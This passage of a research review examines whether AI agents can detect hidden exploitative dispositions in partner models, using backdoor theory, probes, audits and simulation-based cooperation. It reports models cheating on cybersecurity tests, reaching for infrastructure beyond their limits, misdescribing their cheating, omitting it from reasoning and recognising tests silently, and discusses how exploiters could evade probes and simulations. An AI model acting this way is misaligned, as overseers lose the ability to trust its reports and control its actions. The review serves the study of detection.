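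If the agent has its partner's weights, it can recover part of the developer's advantage by running labelled examples through the partner and fitting a new probe that the partner was never trained against. This works best for properties of a text, because whether a reply explains how to make a bomb does not depend on which model reads it. Labels for a disposition do not carry over in the same way, because nobody can label a partner's promise to cooperate as a lie without already knowing that the partner will defect. The agent could train the probe on lies that can be identified from the conversation alone, as the October study did, but none of the studies in this section tests whether such probes still detect hidden goals in a model trained to pass them.

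### Whether detection is always possible

In theory, a hidden behaviour might be impossible to detect even for a reader with complete access and unlimited patience. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this question for backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on particular inputs, called triggers. A hidden exploiter that defects only in one rare situation has a similar structure. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

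1. The attacker chooses a function f from a known class, which answers every input with 0 or 1, and a probability distribution over the inputs.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a small share ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and an ordinary random input, or f* and the trigger. It sees the function's full description and must say which case it is in.

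A class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that gives the right answer with high probability whatever the attacker does. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look alike, leaving the defender to guess.

When the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the variety of functions in the class, usually measured by the VC dimension d. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of outputs. The defender looks at the function's outputs on random inputs, predicts the correct output for the input in question, and rejects that input if the actual output is different.

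Suppose d is 10 and f* differs from f on one input in a million. From 999 random examples, a known learning method predicts the next answer with an error rate of at most 10/1,000, or 1%. The chance that at least one of those examples falls where f and f* differ is at most about 0.1%. The defender is therefore wrong at most about 1.1% of the time, and it can do better by repeating the process with new examples and taking a majority vote. Christiano and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable error is proportional to d × ε, up to the 50% error of guessing, so detection is reliable only when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

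For neural networks, d generally grows at least as fast as the number of weights. A guarantee for a network with 70 billion weights would therefore cover only triggers rarer than about one input in 70 billion. Ordinary testing would soon find a trigger that occurs once in a hundred inputs, but the theory gives no guarantee for the wide range between these extremes. An actual network may still be easier to read than the worst case in its class.

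A real defender also has limited time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if the time needed to defend it grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. They show that any class that is efficiently learnable from examples is also efficiently defendable, but that the reverse is not true. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions about the input, are easier to defend than to learn. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check a tree of moderate size in the time it takes to run the tree once. The defender does this by using the tree's structure, which gives some hope for methods that examine how a network works instead of only its answers.

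Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient strategy can defend the class of all polynomial-size circuits, even when the defender sees the whole circuit. These circuits can carry out practically any computation that a computer can finish in a reasonable time, and large neural networks can imitate them. So if the assumptions hold, no efficient detector can work on every possible network. The proof does not show that ordinary training produces networks on which detection fails.

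The defender in this game also has an easier task than an agent choosing a partner, because it must only say whether a given input is a trigger. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had shown in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable when the defender must judge the model without any particular input. Checking a partner's response to each request is therefore more promising in theory than inspecting the partner once in advance. The agent would need access to the partner's weights throughout their dealings, and a way to withdraw before a defection took effect.

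However, the random trigger is a poor model of a hidden exploiter. The exploiter's builder would choose when it defects, probably where the gain is largest, and the game's guarantees do not cover a trigger that the attacker picks.

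## Dispositions that arose in ordinary training

Researchers implanted the flaw in almost every model discussed so far. An agent choosing partners would more often meet dispositions that developed while a company was training a product. Methods that work on implanted flaws may not work on these, and this is hard to test because researchers don't know in advance which dispositions the model has. Most studies of such dispositions therefore use cases where researchers can check their findings against something outside the model, such as the historical record or the rules of a test.

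### Censored models and the historical record

Chinese developers train their language models to censor politically sensitive subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses these models to test methods for drawing out knowledge that a model suppresses. When asked about the treatment of Uyghurs, for example, Qwen3 usually gives false answers but occasionally gives a correct one, so it has at least some of the relevant knowledge. The developers presumably wanted the censorship, so it is natural only in the sense that no researcher designed it as a test for auditors.

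GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects. The researchers put each question to Qwen3-32B five times and selected the 100 it answered least accurately. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To build an answer key, they collected 20 replies per question from GPT-4.1-mini, which answers such questions accurately, and split the replies into separate facts. They kept only facts that appeared in at least three replies and that another model confirmed, which left more than 1,500.

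The table shows the average share of these facts that a single reply mentioned, and the share of replies that contradicted at least one of them.

| Method | Facts mentioned, Qwen3-32B | Replies with a falsehood | Facts mentioned, Qwen3-VL-8B | Replies with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 36.6% | 14.1% | 45.4% |
| Text completion | 53.5% | 16.9% | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| 16 example answers | 72.3% | 20.7% | 33.7% | 48.4% |
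| Honesty training | 55.4% | 32.9% | 52.3% | 37.0% |

For text completion, the researchers dropped the chat format and gave the model a document in which a "Chinese AI" evades a question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it. The example answers were the model's own truthful replies to unrelated questions. The honesty training also avoided the sensitive subjects, so the additional facts must have come from the model's existing knowledge. Across ten pooled replies to each question, the smaller model stated 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% after it. Text completion also raised the honesty score of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, from 15 to 83 out of 100.

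Filling the conversation with ordinary chat also helped, as did further training on a standard chat dataset. Some of the methods probably work by disrupting concealment rather than by making the model more honest. The difference might not matter to an inspecting agent, but no method removed every falsehood.

Two methods that had been useful on implanted flaws failed here. Having the model write the user's next message lowered both models' honesty scores, although a scaffolded version of this method was among the best tools in AuditBench. A sparse autoencoder revealed little beyond the words already in the text. An agent that picks tools by their results on model organisms could therefore choose badly.

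Casademunt and colleagues also tested lie detection on the replies that were clearly truthful or untruthful. They showed each model its own reply as though another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful replies and 8% of its truthful ones, close to GPT-4.1-mini's 90% and 6%. Asking a model directly about its last reply was less reliable. The smaller model said it had stated falsehoods after 21% of its untruthful replies and 52% of its truthful ones.

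A simple probe caught 86% of untruthful replies from the larger model but also flagged 43% of truthful ones. On the smaller model, it caught 69% of untruthful replies and flagged 3% of truthful ones. The researchers had trained it on pairs in which the statement was the same but the user had asked for accurate information in one case and false information in the other, so its partial success suggests that the models represent some of their censored claims as false. The larger probes in *Telling FIBS* did better on political falsehoods, though they were tested on different models and only on the clearest answers.

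As in Aletheia's Quest, another model can check these answers against public facts, but not a partner's statements about its own intentions.

### Breaking the rules of a test

Reward hacking is a better example of a disposition that nobody wanted. A model that reward hacks gets a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend, for example by editing the tests its code is supposed to pass. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that all five leading models it analysed had tried something similar in cybersecurity tests.

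The tests require a model to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that falls outside those limits or that the rules forbid. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

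The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target and probed the testing software for answers. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a great deal.

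AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not reliably acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was permitted, which AISI thinks may have been a misunderstanding rather than a lie.

The models' written reasoning often gave no warning either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides for each action how much to write. GPT-5.6 Sol did write reasoning, but in 40% of cases that reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it. An agent that could see only its partner's reasoning and answers to questions would have missed many of these attempts, so reading activations might be worth the extra access it requires.

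### Looking for cheating in activations

In September 2026, Leon Bergen and colleagues studied whether internal representations reveal reward hacking. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes one of their set-ups. A model receives competitive programming problems, a function called zzz that returns the answers, and an instruction to solve the problems itself. Any submission that calls zzz is a cheat, so the researchers can label the behaviour with certainty without having trained the model to cheat. Bergen and colleagues found that probes can catch cheats that monitors of a model's written reasoning miss.

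Those probes learned from examples of cheating, whereas Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues looked for an internal state that comes before it. They had three models write stories about 50 tasks, including tuning a piano and repairing a leak. The tasks went well in some stories and badly in others, and none of the stories mentioned cheating. The researchers then subtracted the average activations for the stories that went well from the average for those that went badly, and called the resulting direction "task badness".

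They then measured this direction while the models attempted coding problems with contradictory tests, which they could pass only by cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' overall size in the ten turns before a cheat, and hardly changed in runs without one. The size of the rise separated 48 cheating runs from 48 others with an AUROC of 0.77. Subtracting the direction from the model's activations lowered the cheating rate on one problem from 97% to 39%, which suggests that the state contributes to cheating. However, the researchers had to subtract about ten times the natural rise, so the state probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without intervention.

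No particular level of task badness meant that a model would cheat, since 73% of the honest runs reached the level at which other runs cheated. The measure also didn't work equally well on every model. GPT-OSS-20B scored high when it was failing, whether or not it went on to cheat. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues repeated the zzz test with Qwen, the measure again rose before cheats, but only five runs contained a cheat.

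An agent that inspects a partner only once, before a project begins, may look too early to see this rise. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so the state that makes cheating more likely may be absent from the partner's activations. The tendency to enter that state and then cheat is in the weights, so to find it the agent would have to examine them or make the partner fail repeatedly during the inspection.

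The same pattern did not appear in a different test, in which Gemma-4-31B worked on business assignments and could open a competitor's finished work. The instructions left it unclear whether this was allowed, and neither adding nor subtracting task badness changed how often the model did it. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues infer that the state drives cheating that the model recognises as cheating. If so, a partner that saw nothing wrong with taking advantage of an agent might show no unusual internal state.

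Other work suggests that the signal generalises but has gaps. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) extracted simple probes from coding tasks and used them to reduce reward hacking in ordinary language tasks as well. *U-Space* (2026) compared honest and cheating replies to the same tasks, covering 33 methods of cheating. Its internal measure missed the cheats that did not look strange. However, the researchers supplied those replies, so the models never chose to cheat, and any state linked to that choice would have been absent.

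The choice of labels also affects what a detector learns. *hacktrace* (2026) criticises work that labels a reply by whether a cheating model or a control model produced it. A detector trained on such labels could learn to recognise the extra training that made one model cheat. *hacktrace* instead uses a single model and labels each attempt by what the model did. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, studied models fine-tuned to cheat. A monitor that works on such models would need to be tested separately on models that learned to cheat in ordinary training.

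### What developers find in their own models

Developers can access everything an inspecting agent might want, including the model's weights, activations, training data and earlier versions. Anthropic describes some of its white-box checks in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview and estimated which features influenced the model's behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card, lists features that Anthropic interpreted as strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt and shame over wrongdoing. *Section 4a*, from the same notes, reports that Anthropic concluded this was its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Harmful actions had become rarer, but a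 more capable model could do more damage when it took one.

A feature's name is an interpretation, and a feature for guilt could be active because the model is reading about guilt. Anthropic's June assessment of Claude Mythos 5 connected internal evidence more directly to the model's actions. Anthropic found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A record of the actions alone could not have distinguished this awareness from a misunderstanding of the rules. Overall, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's, and a later edition of Anthropic's card (2026) gives its alignment risk as "very low".

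In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic kept the rating at low for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company also added impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests, so even a developer with full access learned what to test for partly from earlier incidents.

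A model may behave well only because it recognises a test. To address this possibility with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated and then tested its behaviour, including for deception. Using natural language autoencoders, Anthropic had also found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. An agent with the weights of a partner it suspects of being an exploiter could try the same method. It would first have to find the right representation, and it could not be sure that inhibiting that representation had removed every way for the partner to recognise an inspection.

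*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify. Monitors of written reasoning cannot catch reasoning that the model never writes down. Many of the evaluators also come from the same model family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The paper does not claim that the model is unsafe.

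### Counting what an audit missed

In AuditBench, researchers can easily count failures because they know which behaviour they implanted. After auditing an ordinary model, Anthropic can list what it found but cannot calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many dispositions the model has. The pass rate h is just as hard to measure, because measuring it requires models that researchers know to be honest, and nobody can certify that an ordinary model has no hidden disposition.

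One way to estimate an unknown total is to compare two independent searches. If the first finds n₁ dispositions, the second finds n₂ and k appear in both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / k.

Suppose two auditors find 12 and 10 dispositions, with 8 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, and together they have found 14, so they have probably missed about one. But the formula assumes that finding a disposition in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. If both auditors easily find some dispositions and neither can find others, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. Two evaluators from the same model family could easily miss the same dispositions.

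AISI had a similar problem with its figures for cheating. An automated monitor reviewed the runs, and the researchers estimated how many cheats it missed by testing it on examples that people had identified. Assuming no false alarms, Mythos Preview's measured rate of 7.8% implies a true rate of about 8.7% if the monitor catches 90% of cheats, and 15.6% if it catches half. The test examples cannot rule out the higher figure, because they contain only cheats that a person could recognise. AISI therefore treats its results as lower bounds.

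Researchers can get labels they can be certain of by planting an opportunity to cheat and leaving the model's training alone, as Bergen and colleagues did with zzz. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this on a larger set of tasks, with hidden solutions and test files placed where any access is recorded. Every recorded access is real, but a model that cheats in some other way counts as honest, so these rates are also lower bounds. A model that ignores the planted files may still cheat when the reward is larger, or may have suspected a trap. The method shows with certainty whether a model accessed the planted files, but a disposition also covers situations that the researchers did not create.

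Several dispositions can also fit the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. The training record would look the same for either disposition. An investigator can tell them apart by moving the coin, but first has to think of the possibility that the agent is just running to the right.

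Researchers can also let a disposition develop in training they control, then compare the model before and after. This has proved difficult with small models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to produce cheating through reinforcement learning in Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits, which made the process less like ordinary training.

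### Are natural dispositions easier to find?

There are good reasons to expect natural dispositions to be easier to find than implanted ones. The AuditBench researchers trained their models specifically not to confess, while an ordinary model may have had little training to hide an unwanted habit from an investigator. Even the censored models, which were strongly trained not to discuss certain subjects, revealed much of what they knew after simple changes to the conversation. A natural disposition may also affect more of what a model does, which gives an investigator more chances to notice it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes earlier work at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to behave badly in unrelated situations.

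A model trained in the ordinary way may also be more aware of what it is doing than the password-locked sandbaggers probably were, which would give a detector more to find. Anthropic's internal evidence on Mythos 5 suggests that at least one such model was aware of breaking rules as it broke them.

On the other hand, an implanted flaw often leaves traces of its narrow training data, whereas a disposition acquired over a long and varied training run probably leaves fewer, and there may be no clean earlier version of the model to compare with. Implanted flaws are also simple enough for a researcher to describe in a sentence, but Qwen's cheating depended on how the task had gone over many turns, and Gemma's copying may have depended on how it interpreted an ambiguous instruction. An investigator who expected one fixed goal could overlook both. Some models in AISI's tests also described their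 cheating as allowed, and a detector cannot find guilt or an intention to deceive in a model that has neither.

The evidence that natural dispositions are easy to find also comes from an unrepresentative sample. Researchers studied censorship because the models' answers were visibly false, and cheating because models did it in roughly one run in ten. They could not have chosen a disposition that no one had noticed. These studies make it reasonable to expect an inspector to detect common habits that show up in behaviour, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it could detect a partner that cooperates in every ordinary test and defects once, when the stakes are high enough.

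## What the results imply for agents that inspect each other

An agent that chooses partners by inspecting them needs to know its method's pass rate (h) and miss rate (m). No experiment so far has measured both rates for whole agents on more than a handful of models. In the table, an innocent case is a model or a single answer that a good reader should have accepted.

| Experiment | What the reader used | Innocent cases | Did the reader know what to look for? | Did anyone shape the target to resist? | Does it give h and m? |
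|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies of small networks | All the weights | Networks with shuffled weights | Yes, a game strategy | No, though some had rearranged weights | Neither, as no network was an exploiter |
| 2025 auditing game | Replies; automated auditors also had activations and training data | None | Only that there was probably a hidden aim | Yes, to conceal the aim | A rough m for one aim |
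| Llama copy of the 2025 model | Replies and activations | None | Yes, from the list of flaws | Yes, to conceal the aim | Neither, as its builders ran no blind audit |
| AuditBench | Replies, and activations with some tools | None | Only that there was a behaviour to find | Yes, to avoid confessing | m for implanted behaviours, but no h |
| Sandbagging game | Transcripts and activations, later also training | Three of the five models | Yes, underperformance | Yes, and the innocent models to look guilty | Both, but from five models |
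| June lie detectors | Activations and answer probabilities | Honest answers from the same models | Yes, the subject of the lie | To lie, but not to pass the detector | Rates for answers, not agents |
| October lie probes | Activations | Honest denials | Yes, the goal by name | To lie, but not to pass the probe | Rates for answers, not agents |
| Probes used in training | Activations | Harmless or honest replies | Yes, harm or dishonesty | Yes, to pass the probe | Rates for replies, not agents |
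| Censored and cheating models | Replies and activations | Truthful answers and honest runs | Yes | Only the censored models | Neither for whole agents |

Readers did best under the easiest conditions. Crayton's language model recovered nearly every strategy, but the networks were tiny, and Crayton acknowledges that the results may not hold for networks with a million weights. Only the sandbagging game included both innocent models and models built to resist detection, and its investigators classified at most two of five models correctly.

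An agent choosing a partner usually wouldn't know what to look for or whether there was anything to find, and the partner's builder might also have prepared for the inspection.

### Putting numbers into the condition

The model that secretly promotes the cloud provider Bird Labs comes closest to providing both rates. When its prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, the probe built by Hollinsworth and colleagues flagged 94% of its false denials and about 2% of its honest denials. If each answer stood for an agent, the probe would pass about 98% of cooperators (h = 0.98) and 6% of exploiters (m = 0.06), so h/m would be about 16. Under the condition h/m > (1 + r)/r, cooperators would do better than exploiters once their share of the population, r, exceeded about 6.5%. In an evenly split population, cooperators would earn 1.46 on average and exploiters 1.06.

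When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, the probe flagged 2% of the model's denials, the same rate as for honest answers. That makes h and m both 0.98, so h/m is 1 and cooperators never do better than exploiters. In the evenly split population, cooperators would earn 1.00 and exploiters 1.98.

This is only an illustration, since a false denial is not a defection and the model was not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The interrogator also asked about the Bird Labs goal by name, so the probe was tested on one specific denial. An agent meeting a stranger would first have to think of the right goal to ask about. The 6% is a share of one model's answers, not of a population of exploiters.

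The ratio h/m depends heavily on finding the right setting. Suppose an agent knows that one of the two customer labels brings out the goal, but not which, and picks one at random. Its miss rate is the average of 0.06 and 0.98, or 0.52, and h/m falls to about 1.9, too low for cooperation in any population. If it questions the partner under both labels and rejects it after any flag, h/m returns to about 16.

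A real agent might have a hundred plausible settings to try. If false alarms are independent, each extra setting reduces h and m in the same proportion, so h/m stays at 16. But after a hundred settings the agent would accept only 13% of honest partners, and cooperators in the evenly split population would earn 1.06. They would still do better than exploiters but would lose nearly all the potential gains from cooperating.

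Asking several questions in one setting could help with a weaker probe. Across the eight models in the October study, the median probe caught 40% of lies at the same false-alarm rate, which is not enough in any population. If an agent asked five questions and rejected a partner after any flag, h would be 0.90 and m 0.08, assuming the answers were independent reads, which is doubtful. Cooperators would then need to make up only about 9% of the population. Even with independent answers, five questions would leave m at 0.77 for the model that underperforms at maths, because the probe caught only 5% of its lies.

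The cut-off may also differ between partners. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four model families. A probe trained on a base model ranked requests about equally well on two of its successors, even though the relevant direction in their activations had turned by up to 35 degrees. But a cut-off set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on new prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

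An agent could tolerate a cut-off that is too strict. If it rejected 42% of honest partners and still missed 6% of exploiters, h/m would be nearly 10, and cooperators in an evenly split population would earn 1.26 instead of 1.46. If the cut-off were too lenient and the agent missed half of the exploiters, cooperation would fail in any population, even if the agent accepted every honest partner. An agent that is unsure where to set its cut-off should therefore probably make it too strict.

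### Why the other experiments do not supply the rates

AuditBench gives no pass rate because it has no innocent models, and adding some would not be straightforward. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they did not remove Llama's existing oddities, so an investigator could correctly report a troubling habit and still fail because nobody had implanted it. To measure h, researchers would first have to decide which habits an acceptable partner may have. For cooperation, the relevant habits are presumably those that affect whether the partner keeps agreements, and few of AuditBench's behaviours do.

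In the second phase of the sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues ran, the investigators accepted one of three innocent models (h) and one of two sandbaggers (m). With so few models, these rates are almost meaningless as estimates. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91% for h and from about 1% to 99% for m, so h/m could be far below 1 or above 70.

A useful estimate would take many more models. To show with 95% confidence that a method misses fewer than 6% of exploiters, researchers would have to test it on 49 independently chosen exploiters and find that it catches every one. AuditBench has enough models for that, but only 14 different behaviours, all implanted in the same Llama model. Researchers would also need dozens of innocent models that nobody had designed to look guilty, and a new set whenever exploiters adapted to the method.

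### Whether exploiters or readers have the advantage

The first argument against relying on inspection is that there is an incentive to train exploiters against whatever detectors are in common use. Such training has worked against fixed probes. *Did you lie?* did not test its detectors against models trained this way, and calls doing so an important next step. The October probes have not been tested this way either, so even the ratio of 16 applies to a partner that wasn't trying to pass that particular probe.

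The agent that acts may also differ from the one that passed inspection. Its owner can replace the weights, change the prompt or train it further. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, further training on 400 ordinary conversations brought back most of one model's harmfulness. An inspecting agent could check for a simple substitution by comparing the two weight files, but only if somebody it trusts confirms which file is running. If the partner has changed legitimately, the inspecting agent may be able to reuse its old probe, as the study of model successors suggests, but it would need to set a new cut-off.

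However, the condition can be met without certainty. Exploiters need only be less than half as common among accepted partners as they are in the population. If half of all agents are exploiters, the probability that an accepted partner is honest must exceed 75%. If one in ten is an exploiter, it must exceed 95%. *Did you lie?* suggests that safety arguments may need, for example, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal, and concludes that current detectors are far from supporting such claims. Cooperation in a mixed population could work with considerably less confidence, but the agent must be confident about every goal that would lead its partner to defect, while the 95% refers to just one.

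Probes may also work better on larger models. In two of the three model families that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on simulated office tasks, almost every probe did better on larger models, and most had AUROCs above 0.90 on the largest. However, those agents had received written instructions to misbehave. A larger model may represent its intentions more clearly, which helps a probe, but it may also need less training to learn to pass one. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger.

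*Did you lie?* offers another reason for optimism. To pursue a harmful plan across many conversations without being caught, a model may need to be aware of its goal in most of them, which would give a detector many chances to find that goal. This is plausible for an agent with a long-term scheme, but a hidden exploiter may need to defect only once. A habit triggered by one rare cue would be enough, and the model would not have to know about it beforehand.

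Besides the weights, an inspecting agent could ask to see the partner's prompt and records of past dealings, to write its own prompts for the partner, or to monitor the partner's activations during a shared project. Monitoring avoids much of the difficulty of predicting what the partner will do later. With cut-offs that flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best October probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a strong language model that read only the agent's actions.

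At a 1% false-alarm rate per step, about 40% of honest partners would trigger at least one false alarm over 50 steps, if false alarms are independent. Hollinsworth and colleagues had this problem on a second set of tasks with long episodes, and had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" to keep false alarms down. If a single harmful step could not do lasting damage, an agent could respond to a first alarm by checking more closely instead of ending the project.

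Which side moves last also matters. If an inspecting agent can find correctly labelled examples of readiness to defect, it can undo some of the builder's preparation by fitting a new probe to the finished weights.

### Running the partner instead of reading it

The proof-based programs from open-source game theory have to prove something about their opponent, which is probably impossible when the opponent is a large neural network. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run the opponent instead. These programs don't require an explanation of the opponent's behavior, and they respond identically to any two opponents that behave alike.

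The simplest version, which Oesterheld introduced in 2019, has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, the simulated opponent may start a simulation of its own, which may start another. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain contains 1/ε runs on average. The last program cooperates, so the one simulating it cooperates too, and so on back to the original pair.

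With the payoffs used throughout, a program that always defects against this one earns 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. Cooperating earns 2, which is more than defecting earns on average as long as ε is below one half. At ε = 0.05, a defector earns 1.10 on average, and the chain has an average of 20 runs. A smaller ε lowers the defector's average but requires more computing, which matters if every run involves a large language model working through a task.

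Games with more players are harder. A program that simulates two opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and if each of those does the same, the total can grow forever. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, does not always work. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 points or keep 8 for themselves, while player 1 can move 3 points from one of them to the other. Everyone gets 6 if they all cooperate. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, it cannot tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or to punish player 3, so it doesn't know whom to punish.

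Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the earlier rounds by running all the programs, including itself, with numbers removed from the start of the sequence, and then responds to what they did. The count falls with each level of simulation, so the process ends.

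With this shared randomness, the programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could jointly achieve and that give each player more than the others could limit it to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without it, no simulation-based programs can achieve the full range of outcomes that program equilibrium allows. However, they prove a similar result for games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, because cooperating always takes 1 point from the player and gives the other 2.

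A hidden exploiter escapes detection if it can tell a simulation from the real interaction. In the construction with shared randomness, the simulated programs can't tell, because they don't know how many imaginary rounds come after theirs. A language model dealing with a real partner has many more clues, such as whether its tools respond normally, what date they report and whether a payment arrives. Anthropic has found cases in which a model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

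The condition on h/m shows how well the simulation must be disguised. A good simulation accepts nearly every honest partner, so h is close to 1. An exploiter that cooperates whenever it recognises a simulation, and defects otherwise, passes about as often as it recognises one. If we ignore the small contribution from ε, the agent must keep that rate below one third in an evenly split population, and below one half even if nearly everyone is honest. The agent can therefore tolerate some recognition, but the builder of an exploiter would try to raise the rate.

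Simulation also requires the partner's weights, prompt and tools, and any private information it will have when it acts. It predicts one decision at a time, so a long project might need a new simulation at every important step. Cooper and colleagues restrict the programs in their more general analysis so that none can deliberately run forever. A real agent could refuse partners that exceed a time limit, but it would then also refuse honest partners that think for a long time.

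### Cooperating with agents that are similar

An agent might need to know only how much its partner resembles it. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two owners each submit a policy, and each policy receives a single number, possibly from a trusted mediator, that measures how different the two policies are. A policy can then cooperate when the number is at or below some threshold and defect otherwise.

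Suppose the measured difference is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate. If one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9, its policy defects more often but also becomes less similar to the other policy. Its policy now cooperates 80% of the time, and the other policy cooperates 90% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the owner gains 0.2 points because its own policy cooperates less and loses 0.2 because the other policy does too, for a net change of zero. If the other policy's cooperation were worth 3 points instead of 2, the owner would lose 0.1 points overall.

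How often policies cooperate depends on the kind of noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and the payoffs are the same as here, the equilibrium thresholds cannot be higher than the peak of the curve, so even two identical policies would cooperate at most half the time.

The paper proves that, in two-player games, every outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself can be supported by some measure of difference. Full access to the other player's code would support the same outcomes, but the measure has to be chosen to suit the outcome. The measure in the proof gives one value to the intended pair of policies and another to every other pair, so it works much like comparing program text. For symmetric games with separate contributions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the paper also proves that, with a reasonable measure, the best equilibrium gives both players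 the same payoff, so they don't have to bargain over which of many cooperative outcomes to choose.

The researchers also tested the idea on neural networks, using a game in which cooperating means producing outputs close to one complicated function and defecting means staying close to another. The measure was the average distance between the two networks' outputs, plus noise. They first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks, then trained the networks in turn to do as well as possible against each other. In 26 of 28 runs, the pair settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 runs was −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for full defection. Without the first stage, none of 26 runs led to cooperation.

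The paper acknowledges a weakness that matters for hidden exploiters. A network that has learned to distinguish copies of itself from random networks may not be able to distinguish cooperative opponents from trained uncooperative ones, so it may cooperate with opponents that are too different from it.

An exploiter can also be very similar to an honest agent. If it behaves differently on one input in a million, an average over random inputs will differ by only about a millionth of the distance between cooperating and defecting, and noise would hide that. Comparing weights is not much safer, because two of Crayton's strategies can differ in a single weight, and each AuditBench model is an ordinary Llama with a relatively small adjustment. The theory avoids this problem by measuring how similarly the policies make the present decision, but for a trained network that again requires predicting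 what the partner will do.

### Checking how the partner was made

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* ends with a conjecture that agents could cooperate if they could establish that similar learning procedures had produced them. That would require a training record that the partner's owner could not falsify. A developer could save the model's weights at regular intervals, together with the data and code used between them, and publish a short digital fingerprint of each file at the time. A checker could later rerun chosen stretches of training and see whether they produced the next saved weights.

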